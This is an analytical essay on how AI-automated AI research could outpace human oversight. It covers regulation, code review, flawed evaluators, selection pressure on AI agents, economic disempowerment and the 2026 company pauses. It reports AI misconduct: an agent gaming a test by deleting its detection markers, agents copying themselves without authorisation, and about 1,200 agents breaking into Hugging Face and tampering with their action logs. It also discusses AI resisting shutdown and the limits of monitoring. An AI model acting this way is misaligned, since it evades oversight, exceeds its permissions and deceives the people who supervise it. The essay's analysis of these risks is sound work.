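The European Union's AI Act shows how slowly a legislature can move. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 13 March* (2024). Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply a year later. But the Commission could not investigate those companies, order corrections or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

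That is more than five years from proposal to enforcement, long enough for ten 26-week generations or 55 five-week ones. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Some other parts of the law will take even longer. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

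However, the EU spent most of the five years creating powers, and it can use them much faster. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. That was 27 days after its powers began. The Office can also evaluate models and demand changes without a new law. So a slow legislature can still give an agency the means to act quickly, as long as the law fits models that did not exist when legislators wrote it. The agency also needs enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

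Even a quick decision may need slow physical work before it has any effect. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject recipients one by one. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so a faster pace need not favour the attackers.

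In 17 of 25 interviews, AI researchers raised the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted the interviews in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking to researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The interviews can't show how common this fear is in the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were invited because they had published on self-improving AI. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who see more of the technology but have more to gain from high expectations.

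### More work than people can read

Even with enough time for each decision, people may have too many decisions to make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured output by the number of code changes each submitted.

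Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of the increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with co-workers' output in the same months. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Developers chose when to start, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

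At this company, other developers reviewed most changes before they became part of the shared code. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI systems reviewed 19% of changes at the start and about 84% by the end.

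People reviewed more changes even as the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number they reviewed more than doubled. The number with no human reviewer rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

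This does not seem to have harmed the company, at least at first. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case for AI, with many new projects and no limit on AI use.

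Bodkin and colleagues found some evidence of a similar loss of attention in public AI software projects. People still reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes that showed no sign of AI use. But between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for these changes, and to 36% for changes that did show signs of AI use. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the drop only suggests that reviewers are reading less carefully.

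AI can also help people understand what they review. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. When an AI system had commented on a change, 89% checked whether its comments were valid. With a good explanation, a reviewer may understand in ten minutes what used to take an hour. But she then depends on the explanation being right, and checking it uses some of the time she saved.

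### Ideas that people would not have had

Some machine discoveries may be hard to understand however much time people have. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people can learn such discoveries and pass them on. In their experiment, 1,155 people played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each. Players who always took the largest immediate gain could score at most 2,000 points, while those who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach moves worth 400 each and score up to 2,650 (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

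Each group had five successive generations of eight players. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five predecessors, chose one to learn from and copied that predecessor's moves before trying alone. In the 15 groups made up only of people, one player out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In another 15 groups, three machine players that already knew the strategy took part, but only in the first generation. People learned the strategy from the machines in every group, and in nine groups they still used it in the last generation.

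Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can lastingly change how people solve problems if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it and teach it to others, and can see that it works better. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves proved too hard to learn and pass on.

The experiment is good evidence that people can absorb some ideas they would almost never have had. It was an easy case for control, though, because the score measured everything that mattered and appeared at once. If an AI system designs a battery that charges in five minutes, buyers might adopt it because they notice the charging time immediately, but they may not discover the fire risk until years later. The machines in the experiment also contributed only one strategy, and six of the 15 groups still lost it within four generations. Brinkmann and colleagues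 did not test what happens when machines supply a new strategy before people have mastered the last one.

### Skills, approvals and rivals

People who do less of the work may lose the ability to resume it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make supervision harder, partly because operators lose skills they no longer practise. More recently, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors, and on average they were not significantly faster. These developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, but a profession that stops training newcomers eventually loses its skills too.

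Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He can still tell the AI agents to stop. But if he and his colleagues can't continue the research themselves, stopping the agents means stopping the research. People who lose their skills therefore give up more by refusing, even if they keep every formal right to refuse.

Approval can also become a formality. When Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person must still approve the result, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company's definition of "leads" does not require her to understand it. If she doesn't, she has the right to decide but little real authority, like a board that knows only what its managers report. Everyone else in the company may prefer this arrangement, because her approval still makes her responsible if something goes wrong.

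Competition makes careful review harder to sustain, because a company that waits falls further behind as the pace of innovation rises. In the hypothetical case with five-week generations, a company that waits for approval develops about three generations in a year, while a rival that doesn't wait develops ten. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. Companies have sometimes chosen to pause, so one professor overstated the pressure when telling Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

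### What outsiders cannot see

Governments and the public may lose their power to act before AI companies lose theirs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. Such a system can do the work of AI researchers, the company's scarcest and most expensive staff. The leading company can then use the system to extend its lead, and it has a reason to keep its best systems from customers and rivals.

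Stix and colleagues fear that a system secretly pursuing its own aims could help develop its successors unnoticed, or that a company could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders knew. They admit that little is publicly known about how companies use AI internally, so these are scenarios, not findings. They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that the word "deploy" could in most cases cover internal use. If courts agreed, governments might already have some power over these systems but lack the information to use it.

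Companies have some incentive to release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. Those who expected release mostly said that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. But a company may use a model internally before selling it, and if innovation is fast, a few months of internal use could span several generations of models.

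Chan and colleagues argue that a company's own staff could lose control too. As people take less part in research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice and correct problems. For instance, an engineer who no longer runs experiments won't be there to notice an odd result. A system with harmful aims could then corrupt the training of its successors. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside their assigned scope. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may also speed up safety research, which could improve oversight.

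### Delegating review to AI systems

People control large organisations without examining everything in them. The owner of the battery firm, for example, can leave the choice of recipe to a manager. People could similarly have AI systems review the work of other AI systems and refer only the important cases to humans. An AI reviewer that needed one day per model would easily keep up with a new generation every five weeks.

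The software company that He and colleagues studied gives this reply some support, because AI systems took over much of the reviewing there without a visible fall in quality. Bodkin and colleagues object that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has proved that such review is adequate. This standard is demanding, since nobody has proved that human review is adequate either, and a tired developer who approves changes without comment may catch less than a machine would. But people have much more experience of how human reviewers fail than of how AI reviewers do, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

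Delegated review keeps people in control only if the reviewer can recognise the faults that matter. Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90 of 100 faulty changes. A second reviewer that was equally good and made unrelated mistakes would catch nine of the remaining ten. But if the first reviewer missed those ten because its training led it to regard them as correct, a second one with the same training would miss them too.

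People also need a way to check the reviewer without repeating all its work, and random samples can provide one. If a share p of cases is bad, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation for their comprehension audits, in which independent examiners question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must answer without AI. If nobody properly understands a quarter of a company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one of them. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. If one change in a thousand contains a dangerous fault, it requires about 4,600 checks, each good enough to recognise the fault. Sampling can therefore reveal general carelessness with fairly few audits, but it is a poor way to catch rare, dangerous faults. Companies can supplement it by planting faults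 and seeing whether the reviewer reports them.

The AI reviewer must then report the right cases early enough, in terms people can understand. An owner who asks her manager why a cell caught fire can press him until the answer makes sense, or ask another chemist. People can't examine a thousand urgent cases a day, but if the AI reviewer reports only three, they have to trust its selection, which again depends on how well they have tested it.

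Finally, people must be able to overrule the AI reviewer and do something else. An owner who loses confidence in her manager can usually hire another, and the manager knows this. But replacing an AI reviewer changes little if every available system comes from the same few companies and has the same weaknesses. Returning to human review may be impractical if people can no longer handle the volume or have lost the necessary skills.

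These requirements are much easier to meet for ordinary software than for research on new AI models. If an AI reviewer lets a bad change into an online shop's code, payments fail, customers complain, and engineers can restore the old version the same afternoon. But a subtle fault that it lets into the training of a new model may show up only after that model has helped build the next one.

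## Who sets the direction when AI systems propose and select

Slowing innovation would give people more time to check each change, but technology could still develop in directions they did not want. In the evolutionary models, battery makers drifted towards a flammable electrolyte even though people designed and chose every cell at their own speed. When AI systems propose and select the variants, people can lose control of the direction in new ways. They may give the search the wrong target. Competition may favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. Or firms may stop needing ordinary people as workers and customers, and so have less reason to make what they want.

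### How fast a population adapts

Lo and Zhao use a simple model to compare three ways a population can adapt to a change. Suppose a company runs many copies of an AI agent that trades electricity. Every week, each copy bets that the price will rise or fall. The company deletes the copies that bet wrong and replaces each copy that bet right with several new ones. If the price rises in 70% of weeks, the population grows fastest in the long run when 70% of the copies bet on a rise. If every copy bet on a rise, the first drop in price would wipe out the whole population.

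When the price rises with probability p and a share f of the copies bets on a rise, the population loses this much growth per generation:

loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss is zero when f equals p. A loss of 0.1 means the population typically ends each generation about 10% smaller than it could have been.

Lo and Zhao simulated the best share changing from 40% to 60% when only one copy in 10,000 already behaved correctly. The table shows the average number of generations the population needed to eliminate 99% of its initial loss.

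| Type of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Copies never change, but the better ones multiply | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Copies also learn, and pass on what they have learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Copies also try out variants of themselves and keep the best | 6.2 with one variant, 3.9 with ten |

Darwinian evolution is slow here because a few well-adapted copies take time to multiply. The ranking holds only if learning is effective enough. In the simulation, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. If it closes only a hundredth, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, because slow learning gradually removes the advantage that would have let the best copies take over.

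In agent-directed evolution, the agent decides how many variants to try, which affects the pace, but an outside evaluator determines which variant is best. As with AlphaEvolve, whoever sets the evaluator therefore sets the direction, rather than the agent.

### Searching for the wrong target

Suppose that the price still rises in 70% of weeks, but the engineer who wrote the evaluator believed that rises and falls were equally common. The evaluator then rewards a share of 0.5 when the right share is 0.7. Once the copies have reached 0.5, their loss per generation is

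0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

After ten generations, the population is typically less than half the size it could have been. Trying more variants only brings the copies to 0.5 sooner and does not reduce this loss.

Checking real results early on might not reveal the evaluator's mistake. If the copies start at 0.3, moving to 0.5 cuts their true loss from 0.339 to 0.082, so the evaluator seems to work. If they start at 0.6, the same evaluator moves them back to 0.5 and raises their true loss from 0.022 to 0.082. A roughly correct evaluator can therefore be useful at first and harmful later, once the system is already better than the version the evaluator prefers.

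Lo and Zhao describe a similar case in a real design loop, the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. They also cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which optimizing harder for a learned score could widen the gap between the score and true quality.

In practice, people can change the evaluator, but in Lo and Zhao's model it stays fixed and nobody inspects the results. If the engineer noticed her mistake and corrected the target, a fast search would also bring the copies to 0.7 quickly. Faster search therefore makes a mistake easier to repair once someone has found it, provided the copies have done nothing irreversible in the meantime. A trading firm would probably notice its mistake because it would be losing money, but a battery firm whose evaluator ignored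 fire risk might not find out until its cells were in thousands of buses.

Real outcomes can also correct the error without anyone understanding it. In the model, any copies that already behave correctly keep multiplying faster than the rest, whatever the evaluator rewards. Smaller errors do less harm in each generation, so they take longer to correct. If one copy in 10,000 behaves correctly and the others have settled at 0.5, the correct copies become the majority after about 112 generations. If the evaluator's target is 0.65 instead, this takes about 1,600 generations.

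This correction works only if some correct copies remain, and a company that used one faulty evaluator for all its agents might have deleted them. The correction also moves the population towards whatever behaviour makes copies multiply, which Lo and Zhao assume is the right behaviour. In a market, the AI systems that firms copy most often may behave in ways that people would not choose.

### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

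The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects exactly this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. His argument has five steps:

1. **Variation.** Firms give their AI agents different goals and different limits.
2. **Copying.** Firms copy the designs that work best, and AI systems may later design their own successors.
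3. **Unequal success.** An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better.
4. **Weakening control.** Firms and governments that compete with one another hand more decisions to AI and remove checks that slow it down.
5. **Selfishness.** Natural selection usually favours whatever spreads most successfully, even at the expense of others.

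He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building safe ones. An agent is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that keep it running and get it copied, such as persuading its supervisors not to switch it off, even if it has no feelings and no wish to harm anyone.

Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on the time they take. Suppose firms increase their use of law-abiding agents by 10% a month and their use of less scrupulous ones by 12%. If the less scrupulous agents start with 1% of the market, they need 255 months, or about 21 years, to reach half. At the same rates per day, they would need less than nine months. The direction is the same in both cases, but regulators have far less time to respond in the second.

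The first two steps describe what firms already do. The third depends on the law. If fines and lost customers reduced the growth of the less scrupulous agents from 12% to 8%, those agents would slowly disappear. The fourth step has some support. At the software company, for example, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes, although quality did not visibly suffer. Most of the dispute is about the fifth step, because natural selection does not produce selfishness when somebody chooses which individuals reproduce.

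### The reply that developers are breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers are more like farmers breeding animals. Dogs descend from wolves, but people chose the friendlier ones for many generations and got animals that are mostly safe to live with. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the argument philosophically, using Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and is less so the more that intelligent planners direct it. A ruthless market may favour obedient AI if customers and regulators want it.

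The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are much more worried, but they draw a similar line in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Computer experiments have already shown what ecosystem scenarios can produce. In Tierra, a closed digital world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, lists parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races among the results. He agrees that nobody should let AI systems evolve like this in the open.

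The two sides disagree about how close current AI is to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to one because its agents rewrite themselves. Boudry answers that people chose the tests that decide which agents have descendants, so the process is still selective breeding.

Müller and colleagues also object that breeders don't make cows harder to control by selecting them for milk, whereas developers do make AI systems harder to control by selecting them for intelligence. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without trying to escape. This shows that skill need not bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

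Control over breeding may also be spread among many people. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, thousands of users can copy and modify it. Boudry replies that dogs and crops had thousands of breeders too, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dominant, selfish type. His reply is convincing where breeders want different things, but less so where they all want the same thing, such as profit or military strength.

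Boudry accepts that some people will breed harmful AI systems on purpose, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He blames such harm on human intentions rather than evolution. This distinction matters for predicting how the systems will behave, but less for society's control over them, because most people have no more say over a tobacco company's intentions than over natural selection.

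In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeding can fail because breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour in tests. Such tests, they say, can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures, as random audits can. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies, but acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution. An ecosystem would also require the copies to vary, avoid deletion and keep spreading.

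Müller and colleagues want governments to act anyway, because the worst outcome that experts consider possible is the collapse of society. The severity of that outcome is a reason for caution, but it does not make the outcome more likely. Regulators would also need to know when a process is no longer breeding. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that this distinction will be hard to use without measurable thresholds.

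Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably start reproducing without supervision one day, by accident or because someone releases them. They would then be hard to get rid of, since every failed attempt would leave the ones best at evading deletion, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. However, people write computer viruses, so defenders have not yet faced attackers that improve themselves. Defenders would have their own AI systems to help against such attackers.

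The breeding reply defeats the claim that competition alone must make AI selfish, but it does not show that people will get the AI systems they want. Breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they intended. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. The reply also holds only if the breeders are people. If AI systems test other AI systems, choose between them and design the next ones, the selection criteria may gradually stop reflecting what any person wants.

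### When firms no longer need people

People could also lose control over the direction of innovation even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by observing that today's economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and wages have made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century.

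People influence the economy deliberately, for example by striking, boycotting a company or voting. They also influence it without trying, because firms need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people underestimate this second influence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their wages and, unless someone replaced that income, would spend much less. Firms would then have less reason to develop what people want.

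Competition could bring this about even if nobody intended it. A firm that insisted on human workers, or on having people check every decision, would have higher costs than its rivals. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. Expectations alone could speed up the change. If students believe that AI will soon do a chemist's job, fewer of them will study chemistry, and firms will have to rely on AI sooner.

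People might not notice their loss of influence because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people spend 70 of them on themselves. Later it produces 1,000 and people spend 140. They can buy twice as much, but their share of demand has fallen from 70% to 14%. In the models of directed technical change, research follows the largest markets, so most inventors would work on whatever the other 860 units are spent on, such as data centres and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford basic necessities.

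Historical evidence is mixed on whether people have influence because others need them. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people, who had almost no say in what the economy produced. Children and pensioners do little paid work, yet firms develop toys and medicines for them. People who can't work rely on families, savings and the law, which might protect everyone else too. But families and pension schemes currently get most of their income from people who work.

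The share of income that goes to wages has also survived every earlier wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, such as weaving, and workers could move to other tasks, while AI may eventually compete with them at nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on whether AI will do so, which is still an open question.

### Ownership and law

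Even if AI systems did all the work, their earnings would go to companies and ultimately to people, because current law does not let AI systems own property. Critics can therefore argue that human demand will continue to set the direction of innovation, with people receiving dividends instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might share in the growth through capital ownership, government redistribution or a universal basic income.

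How many people this would leave in control depends on who the owners are. Suppose a country of 100 people produces 100 units a year. Wages are 60, shared equally, and ten people own all the firms and receive the other 40. The ten owners get 46 units in total, and everyone else gets 54. If AI takes over every job and output stays the same, the owners get all 100. The direction would still depend on human wishes, but only those of the ten owners. A tax that took half of all profits and shared the money equally among all 100 people would return 45 units to the other ninety, most of the 54 they had lost.

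Owners may also control less than they appear to. If they rely on AI systems to choose investments and cannot check the advice, the AI systems have much of the real authority, even though the owners keep formal authority. Competition may also leave owners little freedom to spend their profits. In Binder's account of an automated economy, it pushes them to reinvest most of their output, so even an economy that people own entirely could spend decades mainly building more machines.

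The law could limit all of this, since people can vote whether or not they have a job. A parliament could tax AI companies, share out the money and pay for research that markets neglect. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would keep doing so. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits depends less on its citizens, and it could use AI to influence what they believe. Wealthy AI companies could also fund campaigns against the taxes.

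Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can also collect revenue without taxing many workers. Several are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it discovered its large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one while saving much of the revenue for its citizens. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they exist beforehand. The comparison is limited because Norway's economy still needs its people and most Norwegians still pay tax on their wages.

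Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could weaken people's influence, but they do not measure how strong those pressures are compared with property rights and elections. Their case for gradual disempowerment is therefore stronger as a warning than as a prediction. They do show that making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because all of these pressures would remain.

### Machine culture

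In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues introduced the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or pass on. They argued that AI now takes part in variation, transmission and selection. Transmission is the cultural counterpart of retention, since ideas survive when people learn them from one another.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of AI systems contributing to variation, transmission and selection. Image generators provide variation when they draw hundreds of avocado-shaped chairs for a designer in seconds. Chatbots transmit knowledge between people who never meet. Recommender systems select which posts and products people see. People also shape AI systems through selection, because companies train the systems on people's judgements of their answers.

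In these terms, each way of losing control of the direction works mainly through selection. The table also shows which of them require misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

| How people lose the direction | What goes wrong in selection | Is misaligned AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong evaluator | The test keeps the wrong variants | No, since a system can follow its instructions exactly |
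| Competition among AI systems | Firms copy whatever spreads, and AI may choose its own successors | Not at first, since owners may order an agent to evade the law, but the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicts would be misaligned |
| Less need for people | Ordinary people's purchases and votes count for less | No, since every system can obey its owner |

Faulty tests can cause misalignment, because an agent that learns to cheat on one may go on to cheat elsewhere. Better alignment could also help developers find faulty tests, because an AI system that understood what they wanted could tell them when a test was wrong.

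Transmission matters because most of the replies depend on people knowing what they want. Breeders, owners, buyers and voters can steer technology, but they increasingly base their choices on information and suggestions from AI systems. Han and colleagues note that recommendations shape users' interests, which then become the data for later recommendations. Even very simple programs can change how groups behave. In one experiment they cite, a few bots that acted at random significantly improved people's ability to coordinate in a network, though the people had not chosen this effect.

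AI may also make the direction of culture harder to predict. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that AI tools describe a culture more and more precisely but forecast it less and less well, because AI is also changing it. The paper compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though the comparison is an analogy, not a measured law. A battery firm could face this forecasting problem if it surveys bus makers that ask AI assistants which cells to buy. If the assistants rank cells by charging time, the survey will show strong demand for fast charging. The firm will then design faster-charging cells, and nobody will know whether bus makers would otherwise have preferred longer-lasting ones.

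## Means of slowing and steering automated innovation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked a company without being told to. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were taking a security test in which each was supposed to work alone. They set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

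Some proposals for dealing with automated research would give outsiders more information about it, while others would limit its pace or change its direction. None would give a society control unless its institutions can learn of a development in time, decide what to do about it and enforce that decision.

### Letting outsiders see the research

Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report on their automated research in a standard form. The reports would help outsiders judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether one has begun, and how well people supervise the AI systems involved. Companies would have to reveal, for example, how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort.

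California, New York and the EU have reporting rules for AI developers. But Chan and colleagues find that current rules either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure.

They also suggest that independent evaluators could work permanently inside some AI companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September. The evaluators would have access like an employee's and would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

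Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had nearly this level of access at Anthropic since mid-October. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not kept the full promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace shows what outside reviewers can learn from access to private documents. According to ETV Bharat, METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Nobody could have learned this from the public version alone, but Anthropic then decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

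Evaluators also cannot stop what they find. A nuclear inspector reports to an agency that can close the plant, but METR's researchers have no such agency to report to in the United States. Their presence helps meet the first condition of control, learning in time, but does little to meet the other two.

Some critics doubt that there is much to slow down. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that recent training methods improve the same kind of checkable tasks that METR measured. He also argues that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, whereas lasting self-improvement needs variety and a substitute for human judgement. He notes, too, that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. These are good reasons to distrust a forecast of runaway progress, but they also support mandatory reporting,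 because Salvaggio and the people he criticises would need the same data to settle their disagreement.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The table also includes two later interruptions.

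| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models close to release, and its largest planned run of this kind | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
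| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Apparently over by 30 November |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI's September pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and did not know whether they were taking comparable precautions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

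Anthropic is using its November delay to protect its models from theft and to move technical staff to safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company says that no incident prompted the delay. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company delayed the internal use of one model and plans to move another 100 employees to safety teams. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

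These pauses show that voluntary restraint is possible despite competition. The two leading companies stopped valuable work, and Anthropic did so less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But the pauses were short. Each company decided when to stop and resume, and outsiders could not order a pause or extend one.

A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable because a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But it means the pledge would have failed when competition was closest, which is also when companies have the most reason to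 cut corners.

Anthropic did not slow down at first after Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay. METR, which was collecting data when the essay was published, found that the company had roughly doubled its pace, and Anthropic kept releasing improved models that autumn. METR's study ended before the November delay began, so its finding does not show whether the delay slowed the company.

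It also matters whether a company stops research or only stops selling the results. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops AI models, endorsed Amodei's call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse of the new models, but if research continued at full speed, governments would find it harder to learn of a danger in time.

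### Speed limits in law

Amodei asked for binding rules before he asked for a slowdown. In June he wrote that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also said that month that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The day before, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

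Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14 days.

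Suppose that each model takes 26 weeks to develop and is needed to build the next. A 14-day wait then lengthens each generation by 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 49%. However fast research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations per year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26.

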